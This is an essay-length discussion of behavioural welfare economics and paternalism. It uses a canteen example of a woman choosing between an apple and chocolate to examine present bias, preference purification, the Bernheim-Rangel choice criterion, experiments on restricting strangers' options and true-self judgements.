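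The manager can sometimes learn from the test that the woman knows what she will want on Friday and objects to it, which is more than he could learn from her order and till receipts. The test works best when she has to give something up to commit, has been in the later state before, and could also commit to the opposite choice. If she declines to commit, he can't conclude much.

### What a planner would have to know

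Even if the manager found out which preference the woman stands by, he would need to know more before he could correct her other choices. Rizzo and Whitman list what a planner would have to know about the people affected:

- what they truly prefer
- how large each of their biases is
- what they already do to counter their biases
- how a new policy would change those countermeasures
- how their biases interact
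- how much people differ in all these respects

The size of the bias matters because too strong a correction creates a new mistake, as a tax of 4 would have done for the woman who gets 12 units of pleasure from chocolate.

A tax based on the correct β can also be wrong if the person already takes countermeasures. Suppose this woman knows that she gives in too easily, so she puts a coin in the charity tin whenever she takes chocolate, and feels this as a loss of 1.8. On Friday the chocolate is worth 12 − 4.2 − 1.8 = 6 to her, and she rightly prefers it to the apple, which is worth 5. If the manager adds a tax of 1.8, the chocolate falls to 4.2 and she takes the apple. The tax makes her worse off, even though he measured her β correctly, because she had already dealt with the problem. She may respond by giving up the charity tin, and she would then choose correctly in the canteen. But if she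 loses the habit altogether, she will eat too much chocolate everywhere else.

Biases can also cancel each other out. A woman might get 10 units of pleasure from chocolate and count only 70 per cent of its later harm, but believe that the harm is about 8.6 when it is really 6. She counts 0.7 × 8.6, which is about 6, so she takes the apple, as she would if she had no bias. The manager notices her false belief and gives her an accurate leaflet. The leaflet corrects her belief, but she still counts only 70 per cent of the harm, which is now 4.2. The chocolate is then worth 5.8 to her, and she switches to it.

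However, requiring complete knowledge of what is on the list would rule out most policies of any kind. Governments tax petrol, for example, without knowing exactly how much harm each litre does.

A defender can reply, drawing on O'Donoghue and Rabin's point about small taxes, that mild measures need only rough knowledge. Suppose the canteen puts a tax of 0.5 on chocolate and returns the money to its customers in some other way. People without present bias will give up the chocolate only if they preferred it to the apple by less than 0.5, so none of them can lose more than that. People with a β of 0.7 who give it up were overrating the chocolate by 1.8, so each of them gains at least 1.3. The tax therefore does more good than harm as long as at least 28 per cent of the people it deters have the bias, and the manager doesn't need to know which ones do.

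The reply even holds for some mistakes about which bias is at work. If the woman has projection bias, her choice on Friday is the right one, so she loses at most 0.5, like a customer with no present bias. She lost 3 when the manager held her to the apple. This is a good reason to prefer a small tax to a ban when nobody is sure which bias a person has.

But the 1.3 counts as a gain only if people are mistaken in giving extra weight to Friday's pleasure. If they stand by that weight, the tax helps nobody, and even a small tax does harm, though less than a large one.

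A mild measure can also have large effects. Leaving a workplace pension takes a form and a few minutes, yet in the study that Thaler and Sunstein cite, automatic enrolment changed what more than a third of new staff did with their pay. Some of those staff may have high-interest debts, and an employer that enrols them on a rough guess about their preferences could cost them more money than the ease of opting out suggests.

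## Whose values decide which preference is called true?

An employer who has to guess what new staff really want may guess what he would want, or what he thinks they ought to want. Krügel and Uhl suspect that economists do something similar when they side with one of a person's preferences, and call this side-taking "perhaps primarily ideologically driven". They infer this from the lack of better grounds, without observing how outsiders take sides, and someone with no good evidence might also follow habit or a textbook. But other researchers have watched people decide what is good for strangers, and their results give the suspicion some support.

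### Removing other people's options

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, let people restrict the choices of strangers. In the summer of 2018, 303 participants came to a laboratory in Cologne and decided which payments another person, the chooser, could pick from. One menu offered these three options:

- €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

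Participants could remove up to two of the chooser's three options. They gained nothing by doing so, and they could instead give advice by writing a message or marking an option as a bad idea. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare him a struggle with temptation.

Across four such menus, participants removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. About 45 per cent set a minimum level of patience, meaning that whenever they removed an option, they also removed any less patient one. Another 38.3 per cent never removed anything. One participant who had removed options explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself". One who hadn't wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion".

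Most of these restrictions were paternalistic in Dworkin's sense. Participants said the shorter menu was better for the chooser in 65 per cent of the rounds in which they removed something. In 26 per cent of those rounds they said it was worse, so those restrictions were not paternalistic.

To test whether participants were trying to correct present bias, Ambuehl and colleagues postponed all the payments in one round by a week. With no immediate money on offer, someone who intervenes only against present bias should remove fewer options. Participants understood what the delay would do, since they chose more patiently for themselves and expected choosers to do the same. But they restricted choosers at least as much as before. They seem to have disapproved of impatience whether or not it came from present bias. By the long-run criterion, the woman who always counts later harm at 70 per cent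 makes no mistake when she eats her chocolate, but many of these participants would have taken it away.

A few days earlier, the researchers had measured participants' patience by having them choose online between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. People might judge others by themselves in two ways. Someone who wishes he could save may assume that others share his weakness and remove the options he would give in to, in which case the least patient participants would set the strictest limits. Or people may assume that others share their ideals, or ought to, in which case the most patient participants would be the strictest.

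The results supported the second explanation. Among participants who removed options, the most patient let choosers take €1.04 less today than the least patient did, when the average limit was about €3. The researchers also made everyone pick a single option for the chooser. The gap in those picks was about €1.60, and it stayed about the same when they included participants who never removed options. So participants' own patience predicted what they thought was good for the chooser, but not whether they would impose it. Participants who never removed options had much the same opinions about what was good for the chooser as everyone else.

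Participants did pay some attention to what choosers wanted. They set stricter limits for choosers who said they were impatient and often regretted it than for those who said they were impatient and happy, though the difference was only €0.31. They also misjudged what choosers would do, because people tend to think that others will choose as they do. The least patient participants expected choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient expected. As a result, patient participants often set a strict limit without realising how many people it would affect. Among participants who removed options, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated that number, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. Telling participants how other people had chosen did not correct the error.

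Ambuehl and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about real policies. They asked participants in Germany about taxes on alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks in Switzerland, which the participants wouldn't have to pay. Smokers were less keen on the tobacco tax than non-smokers, and frequent binge drinkers were less keen on the alcohol tax. If the heavy drinkers had seen their own drinking as a mistake and assumed that others made it too, one would expect them to favour the tax. People who set stricter limits in the laboratory also supported the policies more, even after the researchers controlled for political views. "Ideologically driven" may therefore be slightly the wrong phrase, since personal ideals seem to matter apart from politics.

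This is good evidence that people project their ideals onto strangers, but it bears only indirectly on the canteen. Each chooser made one choice, so participants never had to decide between an earlier preference and a later one. The least patient options were also very poor deals. Anyone who took €4 today and €2 later gave up €9, and only about 8 per cent of participants picked the least patient option for themselves. A participant could reasonably think that a chooser who wanted that option had misread the screen. Ambuehl and colleagues leave the study of doctors and policymakers, who restrict other people's choices as part of their work, to later research.

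### Torn people and their true selves

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. In the case most like the canteen, an evangelical Christian believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely to see the attraction as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way.

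*Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self. Knobe rejects the explanation that they are siding with her second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. The Christian man is a good reason to doubt that explanation, because he too may wish to be rid of a desire, yet liberals tend to find his true self in it. So if the woman in the canteen asks on Monday for someone to lock the chocolate away, onlookers may agree that she truly wants the apple mainly because they approve of apples.

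Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" shaped by society and other people, or from neither. When someone had overcome alcoholism, 65 per cent of participants attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35 per cent when someone had become an alcoholic. Each participant read only one of the two versions.

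Lee and Feldman also described changes that either liberals or conservatives would welcome. For example, one person stopped denying global warming and began to support the environment, and another gave up atheism for religion. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much each change revealed the person's true self.

| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
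|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups saw more of the true self in the changes they agreed with, and the effect was much larger than in the original study.

However, participants' judgements didn't depend on approval alone. They credited the true self with 68 per cent of the good changes, but also with 54 per cent of the bad ones. They were about as likely to credit it when someone began to treat a romantic partner badly as when someone began to treat a partner well. Lee and Feldman mention only this exception, but their figures contain another. When a boss changed for the worse, 59 per cent credited the true self, compared with 44 per cent when a boss changed for the better. This may be because people expect bosses to be unkind at heart.

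Lee and Feldman left out the study of the torn Christian, partly because they considered religion a sensitive and fast-changing topic in America. They confirmed that observers' values affect how they see people who change, but didn't retest whether those values also affect how they see someone who is torn.

A related finding is less robust. Kim, Christy and colleagues (2018), in *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values*, asked people how much money they would want for doing something immoral, such as kicking a dog in the head. When the same people answered both questions, they asked for slightly more when imagining being authentic than when imagining being rational. Two further studies gave the instructions to separate groups and found no difference. People may connect authenticity with goodness mainly when something prompts them to compare it with another way of deciding.

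Values also affect whether observers trace an action to the person or to her circumstances. According to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, people who think abortion is evil are far more likely to say that a young woman decided to have one because her boyfriend had just left her, while people who think it permissible are more likely to find the cause in the woman herself. Theories of bias invite the same kind of judgment, since they attribute one of a person's choices to something like hunger or a nearby temptation. An outsider who dislikes chocolate may find it natural to say that a woman ordered an apple because she wanted it but ate chocolate because it was there.

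### Can a biased judge be right?

Even if observers' values influence which preference they call true, some observers may still be right about what a person truly wants. Parents overrate their own children's drawings, but some children do draw better than others. If an observer would have given the same answer whatever the facts were, her answer is poor evidence about those facts, but it isn't evidence that no such facts exist.

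If the Christian man has one true self, either the liberals or the conservatives are wrong about it, and both may be. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes the writer Noah Millman, who thinks that for Mark Pierpont, a real man in a similar position, "the 'real' him is the one in conflict". The experiments can't show which answer is right, because they record what observers believe about a person and the researchers have no separate measure of what he truly wants.

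Judging others by oneself is sometimes reasonable. The participants in Cologne knew that the choosers came from the same pool of people as they did, so a participant with no other information had some reason to treat herself as a sample of one. Relying on her own preference becomes a fault when she continues to do so after learning how dozens of others have chosen.

Values may even belong in these judgments. Knobe suggests, in a passage The Dish also quotes, that the ordinary idea of a true self includes a judgment about which lives are worth living. If so, a liberal who approves of gay relationships makes no error of reasoning when she sees the man's true self in his attraction to men. She is using the idea as people normally use it, and she is right if acting on that attraction is the better life for him. But this does little to help a paternalist who appealed to true preferences to avoid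 judging how people should live. If he has to decide which life is better before he can say what the man truly wants, he can't cite what the man truly wants as a reason for that judgment.

None of these experiments tested economists, whose theories restrict what they can say. O'Donoghue and Rabin worked on both theories of bias, so they can't simply have been favoring the apple. But somebody still has to decide which theory applies to which case, and values could easily influence that decision.

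Suppose two men plan every Monday to work late on Friday, but when Friday comes, one goes home early to play with his children and the other goes to the pub. They lose the same overtime pay and enjoy their evenings equally, so the formula for present bias treats them alike. If an economist wants to help the second man keep to his plan but thinks the first has remembered what matters to him, the economist is relying on something other than the formula. The economist may well be right about both men, but should say why an evening with one's children is better than an evening at the pub.

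A paternalist can make that kind of value judgment openly. A health minister might tax cigarettes because smoking is bad for people, while admitting that many smokers would still want to smoke after careful thought. This is strong paternalism, and it needs a defence, but it isn't illegitimate merely because it depends on values. Some accounts of welfare explicitly include such values. Leaving people alone also depends on a value, as it did for the participant who had a strong opinion but left every option available. Krügel and Uhl therefore can't reject an intervention just by showing that it depends on somebody's ideals.

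The minister has to give reasons, such as how many years of life smokers lose, how much pleasure the tax will take from them, and why the government should decide. Smokers can dispute each of these. If he says instead that smokers truly want to quit, he can treat any smoker who disagrees as another example of the bias.

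## Can a true preference be defined without taking sides?

When a minister says that smokers truly want to quit, his critics are likely to suspect that he is just stating what he wants for smokers. He could answer the critics with a definition of a true preference that gave the same result whoever applied it. Economists have tried to find one by removing errors from people's preferences, by counting only choices that people never contradict, and by leaving the judgement to the people themselves.

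### Removing the errors

Preference purification means reconstructing the preferences a person would have without errors of reasoning. A purifier treats the woman's two orders as clues to what she would have chosen without such errors, and calls that her true preference. Thaler and Sunstein's test, which assumes complete information and perfect willpower, is the best-known version, but the idea is older than behavioural economics. Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1977 defined people's "true" preferences as the ones they would have after careful reflection and with all the relevant information. Harsanyi also wanted to disregard preferences that came from sadism, resentment or malice. These motives aren't mistakes of fact or logic, so he was correcting people's ends as well as their reasoning.

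Purification is sometimes easy. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, a critique of the method, mention households that buy energy from competing firms. The firms sell the same product, but the tariffs are complicated and many households don't pick the cheapest. We can safely call this a mistake, because which tariff is cheapest isn't a matter of opinion. The Amsterdam snack experiment has no equivalent of the cheapest tariff. The time of day when people order is a poor reason for wanting a different snack a week later, so something seems wrong with their orders taken together, but that doesn't tell us whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

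Some economists purify preferences statistically. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but his answers contradict one another. The doctor fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities and gives losses extra weight, then removes both distortions and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest. Economists who set the present-bias parameter β to 1 do much the same thing.

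The corrected model shows what the patient truly wanted only if the distortions were errors. Infante and colleagues examine this using the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle. A person first chooses between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many people choose the certain $500,000 first and then the 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million.

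Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, forbids this combination. In the theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility u of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If we count prizes in millions and set u(0) to 0, her first choice implies:

u(0.5) > 0.1 × u(2.5) + 0.89 × u(0.5)

Taking 0.89 × u(0.5) from both sides leaves:

0.11 × u(0.5) > 0.1 × u(2.5)

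Her second choice implies the opposite. One of the two has to go if the theory is right, but the theory doesn't say which.

Leonard Savage, who helped to develop the theory, felt drawn to both choices. He pictured the prizes as belonging to 100 lottery tickets and noticed that in each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took. When he thought only about the other 11, he found he would rather have the $500,000, so he changed his second choice. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to become consistent. Savage had not been wrong about the odds either, since the puzzle states them. People who make Allais's choices behave as if they held false beliefs about probability, but this isn't evidence that they actually hold such beliefs.

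The doctor still has to treat the patient. She may tidy up his answers to make them usable, as a statistician might assign a single address to someone with two homes. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation and don't object to it as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered a preference the patient had all along. The canteen manager could likewise adopt a rule about Friday snacks and admit that it is his own.

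### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

According to Infante and colleagues, purifiers treat each person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell. Because of the shell, the agent gets poor information, its calculations go wrong and its decisions aren't carried out. The economist tries to work out what the agent had decided. No economist believes this model is literally true, but Infante and colleagues object that purification only works if people have the preferences such an agent would have, and that psychology doesn't explain where those preferences would come from.

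Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining Joe, an ordinary man who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. They ask whether the position of the cake would still affect his choice.

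SuperReasoner's choice might still depend on how the food is displayed. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't calculate how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth, and his own values may not settle it either. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is in front of him, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it. His self-control doesn't help, because he hasn't reached a conclusion to act on.

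Requiring a truly rational person to rank every pair of options would hardly show that Joe already has a preference between cake and fruit. The imaginary SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, to meet that requirement.

We can also imagine a perfect double of the woman in the canteen. On Monday the double would foresee exactly how hungry she would be on Friday, so she would have no projection bias, and on Friday she could resist any temptation she thought worth resisting. She might still care slightly more about health when full and about pleasure when hungry. If her reasons didn't settle which snack to choose, she could order the apple on Monday and take the chocolate on Friday without making a mistake.

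This argument applies only where a person's values don't settle the choice. If Joe cares far more about his health than about cake, SuperReasoner will eat the fruit wherever it is placed. So the example shows that a person may have no true preference between two options, but not that people never have one.

To choose the display that serves her customers best, Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director needs to know what they want apart from any display. This is a problem because the more the display shapes their preferences, the less information she has about what they want apart from it.

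A defender might say that the inner agent is what psychologists call System 2, which is slow, reflective thinking, and that mistakes come from the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that we can't assume slow thinking produces consistent preferences. Slow thinking evolved later, and its main job may be to help when the automatic processes get stuck. If so, the woman could think about Friday's snack for an hour and still not settle on one answer.

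### Joe in front of the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification as a way of measuring welfare, replied to the critique by dividing it into three complaints: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that economists have little evidence of what those preferences are, and that governments shouldn't act on them anyway.

Hausman answered the first complaint with a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude that this Joe truly prefers fruit without supposing that anyone is hidden inside him. To find evidence of true preferences, he suggested experiments that present the options without bias. He also worries that nudges can bypass people's control over their decisions. That is a reason not to impose a true preference on someone, but it doesn't show that the person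 lacks one.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) retold the story in *‘On the Econ within’* without the word "binges". Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about life's small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, though he thinks one can be too slavish about it. When he sees the cake in the cafeteria, he decides that the pleasure is worth it. Later, when he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror, he deeply regrets eating it. But if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he had to have fruit instead.

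If we say that the man at the mirror speaks for the real Joe, we take that man's side. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self may not settle the question, because his answer may depend on which setting he is in when we ask.

They also doubt that anyone can design an unbiased experiment. Experimenters can test which of two options a person prefers by having her choose between them, or by having her put a price on each and comparing the prices. Neither method looks biased, yet for some pairs of options the two give systematically different results.

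Psychologists can explain why a prominently displayed cake gets more of Joe's attention in the cafeteria, and how the extra attention gives its taste more weight in his decision. They can explain this fully without saying how much attention the cake deserved, so a director who says that Joe gave it too much attention is adding a standard of her own. Extreme cases are easier to judge, since a customer who never saw the fruit was missing a fact, but Joe saw both the fruit and the cake.

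Hausman's answer works best when all of a person's judgements agree. If a heroin user hates his habit while he is craving the drug and hates it just as much afterwards, we don't need to assume an inner agent to know what he wants. The woman in the canteen is different, because on Friday she is quite happy to be having chocolate.

### Tidying up a person's attitudes

Some later defenders of purification do without the inner agent. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) finds it more plausible to think of purified preferences as the ones a person ought to have, given everything else she wants. The philosopher Lukas Beck has developed this into a definition using structural rationality. A person is structurally rational if her attitudes are consistent, however she came by them. She is not structurally rational if, for example, she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires the apple,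 and intends to take the chocolate. Beck defines her purified preferences as those she would have after the smallest change that made her attitudes consistent.

This avoids the objection about psychology because it makes no claim about how she reasons. But she could become consistent either by deciding to take the apple or by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Each requires only one change, and they lead her to choose different snacks.

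A defender can say that giving up on health is the bigger change, since it would clash with her other plans, such as going to the gym. That is a good reply if her intention is strict, but one bar of chocolate doesn't contradict an intention to eat healthily on the whole. Beck also suggests using what we know about welfare in general to break ties, for instance that health is usually good for people. Thoma allows that there may be good reasons to favour health, but an economist who does so is no longer measuring only what the woman herself wants.

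Thoma also has a more general objection. Suppose that a person is looking for a flat and cares about these three things:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nearest countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She compares the flats two at a time and prefers whichever is better in more respects. She prefers D to C, because D is bigger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D, because E is bigger and closer to the countryside. She prefers C to E, because C has a shorter commute and is closer to the countryside. An estate agent who charged her a fee for each change of mind could keep her switching between the three flats until she ran out of money.

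So she has a good reason to make her preferences consistent. But her wishes don't determine which of the three preferences she should change, and until she changes one, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her by her own standards. Thoma thinks purifiers commit a "precision fallacy" when they go from the claim that people ought to have precise preferences to the claim that economists can measure their welfare precisely.

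The woman in the canteen may be in the same position. She could settle on apples or chocolate for Fridays and be consistent either way. If the manager chooses for her, he is likely to go by his own values. Thoma sees signs of this in Thaler and Sunstein's tendency to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier option, and in the statistical methods for correcting choices about risk, which represent people as neutral about taking risks.

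Her objection doesn't cover people who have definite wishes but fail to act on them, and the woman in the canteen may be one of those people.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, rejects the inner agent objection to the view that people are better off when they get what they would want if they were well informed. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists can still use true preferences even if these sometimes depend on context. But they have to find out why a particular choice varies, because the reason determines whether anyone may correct it. The manager might correct the woman's order if she chose an apple because she couldn't imagine being hungry, but perhaps he shouldn't if being full makes her value health more.

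This is sensible advice, though it requires evidence that canteen managers don't have. It also leaves open which context should count. Suppose the woman truly wants the apple when she is full and the chocolate when she is hungry. The manager might reason that she will be hungry when she eats the snack, and so bring her chocolate. But this is the principle Read and van Leeuwen used to favour the later preference, and nobody who sides with Monday's order will accept it.

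### Counting only undisputed choices

Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), proposed a criterion that doesn't require anyone to guess at hidden preferences. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d stands for "ancillary conditions", which may affect what a person chooses but which the planner considers irrelevant to how good the options are. The position of a cake on the counter is one example. If C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation, the criterion is:

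x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

In words, x is better for her than y if she never chooses y when x is available.

An economist who uses this criterion can never tell a person that something she chose was worse than something she turned down. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion with this property ranks more options, and that, under weak assumptions, the ranking never goes in a circle. Suppose it ranked apples above buns, buns above crisps, and crisps above apples. Offered all three, she would have to choose one, but the ranking implies that she would never choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available.

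In the canteen, the ancillary conditions are the day and her hunger:

C({apple, chocolate}, Monday and full) = {apple}

C({apple, chocolate}, Friday and hungry) = {chocolate}

She chooses each snack once when the other is available, so neither ranks above the other.

The criterion can rank some options. If the canteen also offers boiled cabbage and she never takes it, both snacks rank above the cabbage. The woman who gets 12 units of pleasure from chocolate prefers it on Monday as well, by 0.7 × (12 − 6) = 4.2 to 3.5, so for her it ranks above the apple. In the working-paper version, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) concede that their criterion is "not universally discerning". But it fails to rank the options in exactly those cases where people disagree about whether to intervene. O'Donoghue and Rabin made much the same objection to letting any one of a person's successive selves block a comparison.

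The planner can get more answers by discarding "suspect" choices. Infante and colleagues explain that a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to attend to information, to process it, or to do what she wanted to do. The manager might discard Friday's choice because hunger kept her from doing what she wanted. That leaves only Monday's choice, so the apple ranks above the chocolate. Or he might discard Monday's choice because being full kept her from imagining her hunger, in which case the chocolate ranks above the apple. The formula doesn't determine which choice to discard, so he still has to decide which snack she truly prefers.

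Bernheim defended the approach in 2016. As Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) report in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, he thinks it is honest for economists to admit that some of a person's choices are ambiguous. He also gave a narrower account of mistakes, in which a choice is a mistake if it conflicts with information the person has and she would have chosen differently had she understood her options properly. One example is a visitor to Britain who looks the wrong way before crossing the road. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev doubt that this account settles harder cases, such as whether people who drink alcohol or eat too much sugar are making a mistake when the medical evidence is publicly available.

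Bernheim's account isn't quite neutral between Monday and Friday, either. It could exclude Monday's order if the woman misjudged how much she would want the chocolate, but it could hardly exclude Friday's choice, because a person with present bias needn't be wrong about anything. Someone who regards present bias as an error will say Bernheim has sided with the later preference. He could reply that everybody counts a false belief as an error, while only some people count impatience as one.

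Thoma also defends the criterion for leaving some options unranked. If the woman's wishes really are indeterminate, an economist who declines to rank the two snacks has described her correctly. Economists can still use the criterion where people's interests are clear, and Thoma mentions work by Bernheim and his colleagues on pension defaults as an example. The cafeteria director can't wait for the facts before arranging the counter, but she can arrange it by cost or convenience without claiming that her customers truly wanted it that way.

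### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". If the woman is the judge, the manager doesn't seem to have to take sides. In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) acknowledges that the phrase is somewhat ambiguous and distinguishes three situations. Some people know beforehand what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. Others have a self-control problem, and a nudge helps them overcome it. Still others would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or form their preferences in response to the nudge itself.

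The woman in the canteen may well be one of those who would be content either way. If the manager hides the chocolate on Friday, she may eat the apple and feel pleased with herself. If he brings her chocolate, she may enjoy it and be glad he did. Both interventions make her better off as judged by herself, so the standard gives him no reason to prefer one to the other. He could say that she has a self-control problem, but only if he has already decided that she really wants the apple.

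Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the phrase. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), a blogger's outline of the exchange, summarises his objections to both. The first covers only self-control problems, which Sugden thinks are relatively rare. The second covers much more but lets the nudgers' wishes override the preferences of the people they nudge.

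A person looking back on a nudge may still be swayed by framing, so her later judgement may not be a fair standard for her true preference. Sugden illustrates this with a patient called Thomas, in a passage Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. Thomas's doctor draws his attention to the benefits of an operation and advises him to have it. Thomas agrees, and thinks he has made the right decision. Shortly before the surgery, he looks at a medical website that presents the operation in the opposite way, and now he may wish that he had refused. He is still susceptible to framing, as he was before the doctor nudged him. In the next round of the exchange (2019), Sugden argues that a useful standard has to "adjudicate between the judgements that the chooser makes" in different contexts.

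For the hardest cases, Sunstein suggests that we might look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed and active choosers typically select. The first suggestion no longer relies entirely on people's own judgement. The second does, but the office workers in Amsterdam chose actively both times and were familiar with Mars bars, and many of them still changed their minds, so a manager who wants to follow informed, active choosers must first decide when to ask them.

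Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me?* recommends judging whole patterns of consumption rather than single snacks, and asking whether a person's choices over time express the values she is committed to. The proposal is for people who admit to a self-control problem, and it suits them well. If the woman says that she cares about her health and has eaten chocolate every Friday for two years, that record is better evidence of whether she lives by her values than any one bar. But a healthy life has room for some chocolate, so the proposal doesn't settle whether the manager should bring it this Friday.

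### Choosing between values

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think economists must rely on values to infer a person's welfare from inconsistent choices, and should say which values they are using. The table applies three of these values to the canteen.

| Value | What it requires | What it implies for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option can be better for her only if she would choose it in some context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context | Neither snack is worse than cabbage, but either could be better than the other |
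| Consumer sovereignty | Whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context | The apple is better on Monday and the chocolate on Friday |
| Context-independence | The same option is better for her in every context | One snack is better on both days, but the value doesn't determine which |

If her choices never varied with context, an economist could hold all three values without noticing that they differ, because individualism would imply the other two, as Lecouteux and Mitrouchev prove. Once she changes her order, he has to give up either consumer sovereignty or context-independence. Purifiers keep context-independence, so they have to overrule one of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by ranking options only where her choices agree. None of these definitions can decide between her Monday and Friday choices while staying neutral between them.

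Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker version of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy. Economists should take a person's choice at face value only if she knows which circumstances influenced it and accepts their influence. The second condition is needed because an addict may understand exactly what drives him and wish that it didn't. On this view, the manager should tell the woman that people order differently when they have just eaten, and then let her choose, rather than try to work out what she would want if she were free of hunger and temptation.

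This policy rests on a value too, but it doesn't favour either snack in advance, and the manager needs to know very little about her to carry it out. Its weak point is that she has to accept the influence. On Monday she may think that hunger will cloud her judgement on Friday, and on Friday she may think that she was just too full on Monday to care about chocolate. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want people to set such perspectives against each other, but they don't say how the woman should settle the matter if she rejects each perspective when she holds the other. She may know how lunch affects her orders and still order the apple every Monday and take the chocolate every Friday, in which case the manager has no false belief to correct.

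## Does seeing a person as several selves limit intervention or widen it?

If the woman knows every Monday that she will want chocolate on Friday, and remembers every Friday why she ordered the apple, she resembles Schelling's warm boy and cold boy, who never agreed about the blanket. Schelling called such preferences "alternating." Krügel and Uhl report that in 1984 he asked economists to accept that preferences can switch back and forth, at intervals of years or minutes, as well as change in one direction.

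Schelling proposed treating someone with alternating preferences as several selves. The selves may agree about most things but disagree sharply about one, such as blankets. Where they disagree, he doubted that anyone could compare their gains and losses, let alone add them up. He also thought the selves could act strategically against each other, and that managing oneself this way was a normal part of life.

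Krügel and Uhl treat the idea that a person is several selves as a reason for outsiders to hold back. But selves that share a body can harm one another, and governments often step in when one person harms another, so the same idea can also support a good deal of intervention.

### A planner in charge of a doer

Many economists who describe a person as several selves rank one self above the others. Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published the first economic model of this kind in 1981. According to Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, they split each person into a planner, who tries to maximise lifetime utility, and a doer, who tries to maximise utility in the present period. For example, the planner would choose the apple in the canteen, while the doer would choose the chocolate.

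A model of a person as several selves can describe a conflict between them without implying which self should prevail. Embrey presents a general framework that covers most such models, and notes that it would become a theory of how people should decide only if someone stipulated which standard they should apply.

Economists usually side with the planner, partly because the planner counts the doer's pleasure on Friday as part of the woman's lifetime, while the doer ignores everything after Friday. The planner therefore seems more like an impartial judge than a rival. But the planner is impartial only by definition, and the real woman who fills in the order form on Monday may not be. She has just had lunch and may give Friday's pleasure too little weight. Schelling suggested that the impulsive self may be the only one who understands how good a moment of indulgence can be.

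Some writers divide a person into a rational long-run self and an impulsive short-run self, then study how the rational self gets the other to cooperate. The economist Tyler Cowen called this the "command view" of self-management. He thought that good self-management should let a personality grow, and that control mattered less than these writers supposed.

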